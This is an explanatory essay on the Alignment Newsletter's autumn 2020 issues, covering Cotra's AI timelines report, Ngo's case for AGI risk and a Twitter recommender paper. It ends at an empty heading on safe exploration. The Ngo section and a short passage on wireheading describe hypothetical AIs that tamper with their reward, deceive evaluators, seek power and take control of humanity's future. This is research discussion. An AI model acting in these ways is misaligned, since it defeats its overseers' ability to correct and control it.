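# The Alignment Newsletter in October and November 2020: AGI safety from first principles, AI timelines, and issues #121 to #126

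## What the newsletter was and what it published in autumn 2020

The Alignment Newsletter was an email digest of new research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems try to do what their designers or users intend. Rohin Shah started it in April 2018, when he was a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley, and published 173 issues before it stopped in July 2022. It came out weekly for most of that time. Shah also posted the issues on LessWrong and nearly all of them on the AI Alignment Forum. Many alignment researchers publish informal work on these two linked discussion sites, and readers could argue with Shah in the comments.

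Shah began his doctorate on program synthesis, which means getting a computer to write a program from a description of what the program should do. He then became convinced that safe AI was important to work on, and at the start of his fourth year he moved to Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), according to the introduction to his talk *What's been happening in AI alignment?*. The introduction describes him as a sixth-year student "best known for the Alignment Newsletter". In issue #124 he told readers that he liked the main paper partly because it fitted both machine learning and his old field of programming languages.

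Shah wrote for people who worked on alignment or wanted to follow it, and he assumed a fair amount of machine learning knowledge. In a comment on his April 2019 post *Alignment newsletter one year retrospective*, one reader valued the newsletter for "situational awareness of the AI alignment ecosystem". At the time, the relevant work was scattered across conference papers, blog posts and forum threads.

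### The make-up of an issue

An issue opened with its highlights, the works Shah most wanted other researchers to know about. Shorter entries followed under subject headings such as "Learning human intent", "Verification", "Forecasting" and "AI strategy and policy", and a last group covered progress in AI not directly related to alignment. Issues #123 to #126 each had one highlight and six or seven shorter entries. Shah occasionally devoted a whole issue to a single work, as in #121.

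Every entry named the person who had summarised the work. If that person or Shah had an opinion of it, the opinion went into a separate paragraph headed with a name ("Rohin's opinion"), so that readers could use the summary without the opinion. The highlight of #125 has two such paragraphs, one from Shah and one from a contributor who signed as Asya. The separation was not strict. In the main summary of #123, *Inferring what is valuable in order to align recommender systems*, Shah (2020) included his own guess that the researchers could not have run a user study on Twitter, and the summary in #124 has a similar aside about a choice of algorithm that puzzled him.

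Shah wrote most of the text. He summarised 22 of the 29 entries in issues #123 to #126, and three contributors (Asya, Flo and Zach) summarised the rest. He summarised every entry in #123 and #126, but only two of the seven in #125.

The newsletter had a public spreadsheet of every summary it had published, which served as a searchable database of the field's papers. It also had a podcast, for which Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, read the issues aloud. The audio of the final issue lasts a little under seventeen minutes.

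### The six issues

Early issues had only a number and a date for a title. From #54 onwards, Shah gave each one a descriptive title, usually a paraphrase of the highlight's main idea. The titles below follow the index in Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* (2018) on LessWrong. In these titles, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI able to do a very wide range of tasks at least as well as people, and transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

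| Issue | Date (2020) | Title | Highlighted work |
|---|---|---|---|
| #121 | 14 October | Forecasting transformative AI timelines using biological anchors | Ajeya Cotra, *Draft report on AI timelines* |
| #122 | 21 October | Arguing for AGI-driven existential risk from first principles | Richard Ngo, *AGI safety from first principles* |
| #123 | 28 October | Inferring what is valuable in order to align recommender systems | Smitha Milli and colleagues, *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* |
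| #124 | 4 November | Provably safe exploration through shielding | Greg Anderson and colleagues, *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* |
| #125 | 11 November | Neural network scaling laws across multiple modalities | Tom Henighan, Jared Kaplan, Mor Katz and colleagues, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* |
| #126 | 26 November | Avoiding wireheading by decoupling action feedback from action effects | Ramana Kumar, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* |

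Issues #121 to #123 therefore came out in October. So did #120, which GreaterWrong (2020), an alternative front end to LessWrong, lists under 7 October. November had only three issues because Shah published #126 fifteen days after #125.

The six highlights include a quantitative forecast of when transformative AI might arrive, by Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and a series of essays by Ngo on why AGI might be dangerous. The other four are technical papers on a better target than clicks for Twitter's recommendations, a way to keep a learning agent out of unsafe states, measurements of how a model's errors shrink as it grows, and a training method meant to stop an agent from interfering with its own feedback.

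### From CHAI to DeepMind

At the top of #122, on 21 October 2020, Rohin Shah announced that he had "just started as a Research Scientist at DeepMind", an AI company owned by Google. He moved from CHAI, which had identified him as a member in *Rohin Shah Publishes One Year Retrospective on the Alignment Newsletter* (2019). He added that readers who had been discounting his summaries of CHAI papers for conflict of interest should now do the same with DeepMind papers. He said he tried not to favour his employer but could not tell how well he succeeded.

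Issue #125, published on 11 November, was the first to include the standing disclaimer that Shah worked at DeepMind but that the newsletter gave his personal views, not his employer's. Issue #126 repeats it, while #123 and #124 have no notice on the subject.

The new job soon affected the newsletter. In #126 Shah summarised *The Grey Hoodie Project*, a paper by Mohamed Abdalla and a co-author that likens the technology industry's funding of academic research to the tobacco industry's, but declined to give an opinion on it. He wrote that a journalist might quote him in a way he would dislike, whichever side he took. He said that DeepMind had not asked him to keep quiet, admitted that he was probably being too cautious, and doubted that the same worry would stop him commenting on a technical paper. Five of that autumn's six highlights include his opinion, and the other, in #122, is the kind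 of work he commented on freely.

### Readers, and how Shah chose

The best evidence on readership is *Alignment newsletter three year retrospective* (Shah, 2021), published in April 2021, less than five months after #126. The newsletter then had 2,443 subscribers, up from 889 two years before, and Shah had done nothing to publicise it. On average, about 39% of subscribers opened an issue and 4% clicked a link in it, down from just over 50% and 10–15% in 2019.

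Shah was not much troubled by the falling rates, because some subscribers lose interest over the years without cancelling, and the number of people opening an issue had still roughly doubled, from about 450 to about 950. But the number who followed a link hardly changed. By the same figures, it was about 90 to 130 for a typical issue in 2019 and about 100 in 2021. Shah attributed this to summarising fewer items, and summarising them well enough that people felt less need to click.

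That second change was deliberate. He distinguished two kinds of summary. An "advertisement" states the problem and the result so that readers can decide whether to open the paper. An "explanation" also sets out the idea that makes the result possible, unpacks the jargon and gives examples, so that readers can get the insight without opening the paper. Over the years he had moved from advertisements towards explanations, and he described the single-topic issues as the extreme case. His examples included the timelines report in #121.

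He had also become more selective. In 2019 he had worried that there would soon be too much alignment research to summarise. By 2021 there was more of it, yet he covered fewer articles per issue because he had firmer opinions about what alignment researchers needed to know. His views had settled soon after the first retrospective. Before that, he recalled, everything had felt confusing and his opinions seemed to change every couple of months. He acknowledged that he now picked articles partly by how well they agreed with his own understanding of alignment. Other researchers would have made quite a different selection, especially from the academic literature, and the newsletter had therefore become a less reliable overview of the field.

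A highlight in autumn 2020 shows that Shah, a well-read researcher, thought his colleagues should hear about a work, but it is only weak evidence that the work was important. Shah warned readers against treating the newsletter as an evaluation of anyone's research. Steady progress on a known problem might matter a great deal and still not be worth announcing to other researchers, and when he was lukewarm about a paper, talking to its authors almost always raised his opinion of it. A highlight could also be only loosely related to the newsletter's main subject. Shah told readers of #123 that he did not think the highlighted paper very relevant to aligning superintelligent systems, but he put it first because he found it novel and because it tackled a similar problem in systems already in use.

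The retrospective also explains why so few names appear in the bylines. In the summer of 2019, the newsletter had slipped to one issue every two weeks. Shah called for contributors and took on six, giving him nine possible writers besides himself, and the newsletter became weekly again. Most of the new contributors wrote a fair number of summaries and then gradually left. By April 2021, over half of the nine had stopped writing. Shah did not replace them because he needed less help as the newsletter covered fewer papers and increasingly gave his own views.

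### The end of the newsletter

The newsletter came out regularly until the start of 2022. The audio version of #171, an issue about disagreements between optimists and pessimists over alignment, was released on 23 January (Alignment Newsletter Podcast, *Alignment Newsletter #171*, 2022). Nothing appeared for more than five months after that, although the mailing list was still growing. It had over 2,600 subscribers in May 2022, according to the *Alignment Newsletter* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement.

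Issue #172, titled "Sorry for the long hiatus!", followed on 5 July. Shah explained that he had been very busy and was "also a bit tired of writing it". He meant to start again but would not promise a weekly schedule. The issue had no research summaries, only job advertisements, prizes and other announcements whose deadlines had not yet passed. Issue #173, a normal issue, came out on 21 July and opened with two DeepMind papers on large language models. It is the last entry in the podcast's catalogue, *Explore every episode of the podcast Alignment Newsletter Podcast*.

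### Some machine-learning terms

A phone keyboard that suggests the next word can illustrate a few ideas that the highlighted works rely on. The suggestions come from a model, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Given the words typed so far, the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next.

Loss measures how wrong those predictions are. One common measure is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word the owner typed. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is 2 if that probability was 1/4, 6 if it was 1/64, and 0 if it was 1. Training adjusts the parameters a little at a time to lower the average loss over a very large number of examples.

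Reinforcement learning uses rewards instead of right answers. Suppose the keyboard can now show only one suggestion and scores a point each time the owner taps it. The point is the reward, the keyboard is the agent, the owner and the text so far are its environment, and the rule it uses to choose a suggestion from that text is its policy. The keyboard tries suggestions and adjusts its policy towards whatever earned points. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the general cycle in the same terms: the agent acts, the environment returns a reward and an observation of its current state, and over many rounds the agent arrives at a policy that usually aims at the highest expected reward.

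The agent has to divide its efforts between exploration (trying actions whose results it does not yet know) and exploitation (repeating what has worked). A failed experiment is harmless for a keyboard but can lead to a crash for a robot, which is the difficulty behind issue #124.

The reward can also differ from what the owner wants. A keyboard rewarded for taps may score well by suggesting words that people tap out of habit and then delete. Similarly, a social network that counts clicks may recommend posts its users would rather not have seen, the problem discussed in #123. If the keyboard could write to the file where the phone stores its score, the policy with the highest reward would be to write in a high score and ignore the typing. Researchers call this tampering, or wireheading, and it is the subject of #126.

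## 14 and 21 October: when transformative AI might arrive, and why it might be dangerous

Issue #121 covered only Ajeya Cotra's draft report on when transformative AI might arrive. The report was a "worldview investigation", Open Philanthropy's name for research into the large questions on which its grant-making depends. A funder who expects transformative AI in 2030 would pay for different work from one who expects it in 2100. Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) dates most of the research to between May 2019 and July 2020. Cotra posted the draft on LessWrong on 18 September 2020, in *Draft report on AI timelines*, and asked readers not to share the key graphs on social media because many of the numbers were in flux and the conclusions were not Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

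The method's forecast for each future year is the probability that the biggest spender could afford the computation needed to train a transformative model. Most of the draft deals with how much computation is needed, which Cotra estimates from biology.

### From a brain to a training run

Cotra assumes that a trained model would probably be transformative if it used about as much computation as a human brain. For the brain's computation, Cotra relied heavily on another Open Philanthropy investigation, Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways to estimate this. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Carlsmith's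 figure is for running such a system, and training one takes far more computation.

Cotra also settled on a median of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, then adjusted it for the quality of current algorithms. Shah explained that without this adjustment, a forecaster in 1980 would have reached the same estimate from the same brain, despite having algorithms forty years less advanced. Cotra therefore compared human designs with evolved ones. An analysis by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had found human artefacts 100 to 1,000 times less energy-efficient. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, used about as much computation as a bee's brain, and Cotra found it reasonable to call it about as sophisticated as a bee. On the other hand, a useful AI doesn't need many of the skills that evolution gave people for survival. Cotra weighed these considerations by intuition, raised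 the median tenfold to 10¹⁶, and made the range of uncertainty much wider.

A model of that size would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Cotra used scaling laws, the subject of #125, to estimate how many training examples it would need, and her median was about 10¹³. If each example takes one second of the model's time, training takes 10¹⁶ × 10¹³ = 10²⁹ FLOP. Cotra's distribution was centred on 10³⁰ FLOP, and Shah suspected the gap arose because she had computed with whole distributions while he had multiplied medians.

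However, an example may take much longer than a second. Cotra uses the term "effective horizon" for roughly how long the model must act before it gets meaningful feedback. This is almost no time for a model that predicts the next word, but might be years for one that learns to run research projects. Plausible horizons range from one second to a billion seconds (32 years), so the horizon can multiply the computation needed for training by up to a billion. Cotra split this range into three anchors and added three others based on different biological facts.

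| Anchor | Starting point | Training FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | All that one brain computes in 32 years | 10²⁴, before an upward adjustment for human engineering | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within about 17 minutes | about 3 × 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Model with 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters, the information in the human genome | a little above the short horizon | 10% |
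| Medium horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | about 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback after 12 days to 32 years | about 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All that animal brains computed over evolutionary history | about 10⁴¹ | 10% |

(The short-horizon figure is 10³⁰ times 30, the middle of that anchor's range on a logarithmic scale.) The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six anchors greatly underestimate the requirement, according to a guide to the draft by Epoch AI, which studies AI trends. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor little weight because it implies that transformative AI was already possible or very close in 2020, when neural networks had few major economic uses.

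### When someone could pay for it

Three trends bring the required computation within reach. Cotra estimated that the price of a given amount of computation halves every 2.5 years, and that better algorithms halve the amount needed every two to three years. The algorithmic estimate is slower than the halving every 16 months measured on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, where researchers had been trying hard to reduce the computation needed. The third trend is growing spending on training runs. The most expensive run in a published paper was AlphaStar's, at about 10²³ FLOP and $1 million. Cotra expected a $1 billion run by 2025, with spending then doubling about every two years until about 2040.

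Each trend eventually levels off. Cotra based the limit on spending on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which suggest that a government can devote about 0.75% of GDP to a project for four years. She rounded this up to 1% for five years and assumed that a whole project costs five times as much as its final training run. The most that can be spent on one run is therefore 1% of the largest country's annual GDP.

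An example with invented numbers shows how these factors combine. Suppose that training needs 10³⁰ FLOP and the biggest spender can afford 10²⁶. The gap is a factor of 10,000, or about 13.3 halvings of the cost. If the price of compute and the amount required each halve every 2.5 years, the cost of the run halves every 1.25 years. With constant spending, the run becomes affordable after 13.3 × 1.25, or about 17 years. If spending also doubles every two years, the wait falls to about ten. The choice of anchor matters so much because a horizon a thousand times longer would add more than twelve years to the wait under constant spending.

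With Cotra's weights, the model gives a 10% chance that someone can afford the run by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, as quoted in Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022). Transformative AI might not follow immediately, because data might be short, practical problems might take years, or regulation might stop the work. It might also come sooner, because researchers might find a cheaper route, or because an AI that is superhuman at some things and poor at others might be enough to change the world. Cotra guessed that these considerations roughly cancelled out, and rounded her median to 2050. The earliest median she found plausible was 2040 and the latest 2080.

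### Shah's version and the case against biology

Shah "really liked" the draft and adopted its graph, slightly edited, as his own forecast, with a median of about 2055. He said he rarely found a quantitative model compelling enough to do this. He dropped the genome anchor because he saw no reason why the same scaling laws should hold for such a compact model. He also moved weight from long horizons to short and medium ones. He calculated that even if a scientist needs a full working year to produce one data point, that is 2,000 hours, or 7 million seconds, which is near the bottom of the long-horizon range.

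His other changes made the date later. A $1 billion run by 2025 implied a project of perhaps $10 billion, about 40% of Google's yearly research budget, and he thought that too high for a median guess. He also expected delays from public backlash and from the work of making systems aligned and reliable enough to sell. A reader disputed the last point in the comments, arguing that a trading firm could profit from an unreliable AI by limiting the money it controlled, and so might never have a commercial reason to stop and make it safe. Shah replied that he did not see how a trading system would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution had.

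Other critics questioned using brains or evolution to estimate the requirement at all. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, argued at length that machines may use computation so differently from brains that we can learn little about one from the figure for the other. He expected AI sooner than Cotra did. Alexander notes that Yudkowsky had offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

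Cotra's draft contains a partial reply. She uses the brain as a reference point without claiming that AI will work like one. She also corrects for the quality of human engineering, spreads her estimate over many orders of magnitude and invites readers to substitute their own weights. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's chief executive, replied that most of Yudkowsky's criticism concerned assumptions that Cotra had explicitly not made. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific weaknesses people had pointed out to him but still found the method useful.

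That defence works better for the late end of the forecast than for the middle. Even if researchers can do no better than rerun natural selection, 10⁴¹ FLOP should be enough, so the evolution anchor is something like an upper limit on the compute needed. Nothing in biology rules out a method that needs much less compute. The median of 2052 therefore depends on how Cotra weighted anchors that lie up to seventeen orders of magnitude apart. The economist David Roodman reviewed an early version in April 2020, and *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* mainly criticises this "ecumenical" approach.

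In 2020 Cotra gave transformative AI about a 15% chance of arriving by 2036. In August 2022 she moved her median estimate from about 2050 to about 2040.

Many later forecasters expect transformative AI much sooner, based on what AI systems can already do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that the length of tasks, mostly in software, that the best models could complete with a 50% success rate had been doubling about every seven months and had reached about an hour. *AI 2027* (April 2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a scenario in which AI overtakes the best human AI researchers during 2027. AI could take years longer to transform the economy, but even so, 2050 now looks late as a median. Cotra's framework has held up better than her central estimate, because a reader in 2020 who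 put most weight on the short horizon would have got a much earlier date from the same spreadsheet.

### The second species argument

The highlight of #122, a week later, was *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020), which sets out the case that AGI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Ngo had recently left full-time technical safety research for a doctorate, partly because he thought that examining such arguments was more neglected. He thought the early arguments for this risk fitted modern machine learning badly, and the recent ones were brief and scattered. His sequence runs to about 15,000 words.

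People control the world because their intelligence lets them organise complex societies and build advanced technology. If AIs become better at those tasks and do not want to obey people, humanity could become "only Earth's second most powerful 'species'". Ngo calls this the second species argument and divides it into four premises. He thinks each has a significant chance of coming true unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it.

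The first premise is that people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves. Ngo follows Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, in defining intelligence as the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks. One reason to doubt the premise is that machines learned to beat people at Go by practising it millions of times, and nobody can give them millions of careers as a chief executive. Ngo answers that developers can instead train a system to acquire general skills that it then applies to new tasks with little or no further practice, as people do and as the language model GPT-3 had begun to do.

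Once such systems reach human level, he expects them to surpass it, because they would have more computation, better algorithms and more data. They could also copy themselves, learn from one another and improve their own design. When Shah posted a draft of his summary under the sequence, Ngo objected that it blurred this last group of advantages. He explained that humans became clever largely through culture, and that the standard arguments about AI ignored what many AIs might achieve by interacting. Shah admitted that he had found it hard to see the point of that section.

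### Goals without utility functions

Ngo departs furthest from earlier writers on the second premise, that these AIs will pursue large-scale goals of their own. The older case started from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence. More resources, better technology and continued existence make almost any ambitious goal easier to reach, so an agent with such a goal has a reason to seek power. To show that an advanced AI would be such an agent, writers often described it as maximising expected utility, which means it assigns a number to every outcome and chooses the action with the highest probability-weighted average of these numbers.

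Ngo accepts instrumental convergence but thinks the utility framework cannot support it, because practically any behaviour maximises some utility function. A machine that twitches at random, for example, maximises the function that scores those exact twitches highest. We therefore can't infer whether an AI will seek power from the fact that it maximises utility. Ngo also finds little help in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's suggestion to treat a system as if it had beliefs and desires when doing so helps to predict it, which works only if we already have some idea of the system's goals.

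Ngo looks instead at the kind of thinking a system does. An agent is more goal-directed the more it has of six traits:

- self-awareness: it understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world
- planning: it considers many possible courses of action, including long ones
- consequentialism: it chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes
- scale: it takes account of effects that are far away or far in the future
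- coherence: all its parts work towards the plan it judges best
- flexibility: it changes the plan when circumstances change.

Each trait comes in degrees. A calculator probably has none of them. A satellite navigation system is slightly consequentialist, since it sends drivers round a traffic jam. A system that only answers questions could be very intelligent but lack planning.

This last example leads to the best objection to the premise, which Ngo raises himself. Language models might keep improving until they can answer questions that no human can, without acquiring any of the six traits. The human visual system also does sophisticated work without having goals. Ngo thinks agency is a set of abilities that appear only if training selects for them, and he gives several reasons why it might. An agent that learns in a rich, open-ended environment does better if it plans ahead. Companies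 will want AIs that can work out for themselves how to do a broad job. An AI that could modify itself would have a reason to become more agentic, since that would help it reach whatever goals it had.

Training tasks are short and small, so it is not obvious why they would produce large-scale goals. Ngo points out that some people devote their lives to causes on the other side of the world or to events centuries away, even though evolution never rewarded anyone for caring about such things. Goals refer to concepts, so they broaden as an agent applies those concepts to new situations. For example, an AI that was always rewarded for gathering resources in a simulation might come to want as many resources as possible everywhere. Nobody knows how to predict which concepts an AI will learn or how they will generalize, and Ngo acknowledges that the problem looks intractable.

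### Misalignment and control

The third premise is that the AIs' goals will conflict with ours. Ngo thinks this could happen even if developers choose the reward, because an agent's design objective can differ from the goals it ends up with. Evolution designed insects to sustain complex societies, but no insect has that aim. Similarly, a reward function shapes an agent's motives but may not match them. Human wishes are complex, evaluators cannot always recognise good behaviour, and the training data may fit several goals equally well. If gaining influence helps an agent during training, the agent may learn to want influence for its own sake.

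One reader on LessWrong doubted that this would produce anything like the traditional scenario of an AI that turns the world into paperclips. The reader argued that training on many different tasks would give an AI a mixture of values suited to those tasks, and that no known method would produce a capable AI with a single absurd aim. This objection is stronger against the older stories than against Ngo's argument. Ngo assumes only that an AI would have large-scale goals that people would not endorse, and a mixture of values could include some.

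The fourth premise is that misaligned AIs would gain control of humanity's future. People would presumably notice and resist, and they own the computers. Ngo argues that the outcome depends on how fast AI develops, how well people can see what the systems are doing, how tightly they restrict the systems in use, and how well governments and companies cooperate. Superhuman technology and coordination would favour the AIs, while slow progress and good monitoring would favour people. Another reader objected that an AI in charge of vital systems could destroy humanity without being a full agent. Ngo had noted that AIs might gain power because people hand it to them, but left that possibility largely outside his argument.

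In his conclusion, Ngo ranks the premises by how confident he is in each, assuming the earlier ones hold. He is most confident about superhuman intelligence, then loss of control, then misalignment, and least confident about large-scale goals. The doubts compound, so if each of the four premises had a probability of 80% (an invented figure), the whole argument would have a probability of about 41%. Ngo also worries that his account of goals relies too much on human psychology, though he sees no clear way to reason about general intelligence without it. He borrows an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If a message from space announced that aliens would land within a century, humanity should prepare even if it doubted both the message and the aliens' hostility. Ngo warns against applying the analogy to probabilities far below 1%, because estimates that low would probably mean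 that the underlying concepts were confused.

Shah called the sequence a good "updated case" for AI risk, focused on AI that comes from training machine-learning models, in a draft opinion he posted under it. He would have made somewhat different points, but he thought Ngo's were enough to show that humanity has work to do.

Ngo later rebuilt the argument with Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), a paper for machine-learning researchers. They start from how developers already train large models, first on a great deal of data and then with rewards based on human judgement. A model trained this way could learn to deceive its evaluators when deception earns more reward, form goals that persist outside its training, and seek power to achieve them. The paper has less than the original on what agency is and more on how particular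 training methods could produce it, the part of the argument Ngo had been least confident about in 2020. It also makes claims that researchers can test on real models.

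## 28 October and 4 November: inferring what users value, and exploring without accidents

Issues #123 and #124 turned from AGI to problems engineers already had in 2020. The first concerns recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts a social network shows to each person. Most aim for engagement, such as clicks, likes and replies. But people also reply to a post because it made them angry, or click on it only to find out what it is. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) proposed a way to estimate whether the user valued the post and to aim for that instead. Belli worked at Twitter, Milli was an intern there and Hardt was a paid consultant, so they could try the method on Twitter's data.

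### Value as a hidden variable

An engagement target is usually a weighted sum of user behaviours. An engineer decides how many clicks a retweet is worth, and the system ranks posts by their expected total. It is hard to know whether the weights are right. Milli and colleagues borrowed an approach from the social sciences, where researchers often measure things they cannot observe directly, such as socio-economic status. They treated value as a hidden variable V, which is 1 if the user values the post and 0 if not, and the user's behaviours as evidence about it. The new target is P(V = 1 | A, B), the probability that the user values the post given the user's behaviours. A is one special behaviour, called the anchor, and B is all the others.

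The anchor needs a clear meaning. Likes are unsuitable because people also use them to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation. Twitter had a "See less often" button, and the researchers assumed that nobody clicks it on a tweet they value. Few tweets get such a click, but those that do show how people behave in general towards tweets they don't value.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose users value half of all posts, like 10% of all posts, and like 2% of the posts they mark "See less often". Suppose also that liking a post and clicking "See less often" are independent once we know whether the user values the post. The 2% rate then applies to all the posts they don't value. Out of 1,000 posts, the 500 they don't value get 10 likes. All 1,000 get 100 likes, so the 500 valued posts get the other 90. Users therefore like 18% of the posts they value, and the probability that they value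 a post they have liked is 90/100, or 0.9.

Milli and colleagues simply assume that users value half of all posts. If users valued 80%, the answer would be 0.96 instead of 0.9, and the probabilities for other behaviours would shift too. But the behaviours would stay in the same order, which is all a ranking system needs.

Real behaviours depend on one another, since a user has to open a tweet before replying to it. The researchers therefore drew a graph with an arrow from each variable to those that depend on it directly. They proved that records of past behaviour are enough to calculate P(V | A, B) if the designer also supplies:

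- P(V), the share of posts that users value
- P(V = 1 | A = 1), the probability that a user values a post despite clicking the anchor, which they set to zero
- P(parents of A | V), how often users show the behaviours that lead to the anchor, for posts they value and for posts they don't
- the graph, in which the anchor must depend on value, must have no arrows leading out of it, and must be equally strong evidence whatever the user did before clicking it.

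The third item is the hardest to justify. To estimate it, Milli and colleagues compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones. If users opened 10% of the random notifications and 25% of the chosen ones (invented figures again), they would open 10% of notifications they don't value and 40% of those they do. However, an algorithm trained to get clicks will get more of them whether or not people value the notifications, and this calculation would count all the extra clicks as signs of value. The researchers acknowledged this problem. Because of it, their method can still partly optimise for engagement, as the old target did, through the few behaviours that lead to the button.

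### What the model learned on Twitter

The researchers fitted their model to three days of data on notifications that recommended tweets to users. They checked whether the probabilities made sense and compared the full graph with two simpler models. They did not report whether engagement rose or fell, because that would not test a measure meant to differ from engagement. The table gives the probability that a user valued the tweet, given one behaviour. Before any behaviour is observed, that probability is 0.5.

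| Behaviour | All behaviours independent given V | Graph without arrows from clicking and opening to the button | Full graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked the notification in the app | 0 | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Opened it from the phone's home screen | 0 | 0.442 | 0.685 |
| Watched the video | 0 | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Replied | 0.358 | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Stayed on the tweet for over 12 seconds | 0 | 0.245 | 0.948 |

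The middle model follows Twitter's interface, which let people click "See less often" without opening the tweet. Yet it treats most behaviours, including clicks, as signs that the user did not value the tweet. The researchers found that people tended to look at a tweet before they rejected it. In the toy case, suppose users click on 20% of all posts but on 30% of those they mark "See less often". A model that leaves out this link applies the 30% rate to all 500 posts that users don't value. This assigns 150 of the 200 clicks to those posts, so the model estimates that users value only a quarter of the posts they click on. If the rate for marked posts were 50%, those 500 posts would get 250 of the 200 clicks, and the probability of value would be negative. The simplest model produced many negative probabilities, which the researchers replaced with zeros.

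With the missing arrows added, every behaviour except opting out of notifications became a sign of value. In the full model, a long session in the app was also stronger evidence of value if the notification had brought the user there. The probability of value was 0.906 for people who opened the notification from the home screen and 0.641 for those who clicked on it while already in the app.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. The researchers added the arrows after seeing results they thought were wrong, so the final results unsurprisingly matched their expectations. They listed five kinds of evidence that psychologists use to judge whether a test measures what it should, but examined only one. They did not ask users which tweets they valued, or test whether the new target improved anyone's notifications.

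In Alignment Newsletter #123, Shah thought the paper "might have made substantial progress" on aligning existing recommender systems. He was wary of the graph, because a single wrong assumption about independence could lead to bad conclusions, as it had with clicks. He suggested that designers stop treating the arrows as causes and add many more of them. For example, he thought the model counted a like and a retweet as separate evidence, when the two together might mean more than their sum. Adding arrows would not help with the anchor. It cannot have outgoing arrows, and each new arrow into it requires another estimate from the rough comparison of random and chosen notifications.

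He thought the paper was not very relevant to superintelligent systems because people have to build in their own knowledge of what the anchor means. That is easy for a button labelled "See less often", but a more general system would probably have no equivalent. He still thought alignment researchers should follow such work, because problems with today's objectives might recur in more capable systems.

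### What later research found about engagement

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues ran the kind of survey that the 2020 paper lacked. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), they asked 806 Twitter users about the first ten tweets that the site's algorithm chose for them and the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. The algorithm's choices expressed more anger than the latest tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the user's political opponents (by 0.24). Users wanted to see the algorithm's choices only slightly more than the latest tweets (0.06), and they liked its political tweets less (−0.18). Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. This supports the 2020 paper's premise that what users engage with can differ from what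 they value.

Asking people what they want also had a drawback. When the researchers reranked each user's tweets by the user's answers, the top ten became less angry and less partisan. But partisanship fell almost entirely because the top ten included fewer tweets by the user's political opponents, and hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced this hostility without giving users more tweets from their own side. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per user to rerank, and their participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, so a real platform might get different results.

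Platforms continued to use weighted sums. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking relied on predictions of ten kinds of engagement. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) explains that designers can understand and adjust such weights. They can also allow for publishers who try to game the weights, which models that infer hidden value usually cannot do. But Facebook once gave every emoji reaction five times the weight of a like, and its staff found that the weight on the angry emoji increased misinformation and toxic content.

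Milli and colleagues proved that, if publishers do not game the system, the weight that is best for users is proportional to a behaviour's "value-faithfulness" divided by its variance. Value-faithfulness is how much more likely users are to show the behaviour towards the better of two items, and variance measures the random error in predicting it. Suppose clicks have a value-faithfulness of 0.2 and a variance of 0.01, while likes have 0.4 and 0.08. The ratios are 20 and 5, so clicks should get four times the weight of likes, even though a like is better evidence of value. For the same reason, a rare behaviour such as clicking "See less often" may deserve little weight in a weighted sum. When they applied the formula to about 70 million web links shared on Facebook, it also reduced misinformation, which their definition of value did not include.

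Newer methods rely less on inferring value from behaviour. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) used language models to label the values that tweets express, then reranked people's own Twitter feeds by such values. The first experiment tested whether participants could tell the new feeds from the usual one, and confirmed that the ranking worked. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found that ranking by what young American adults said they wanted could usefully complement engagement ranking. Northwestern University (2026) reported a two-month experiment with about 20 million posts, in which one feed demoted toxic posts and very frequent posters and promoted constructive dialogue. That feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people still enjoyed the platform.

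### Shields for a learning agent

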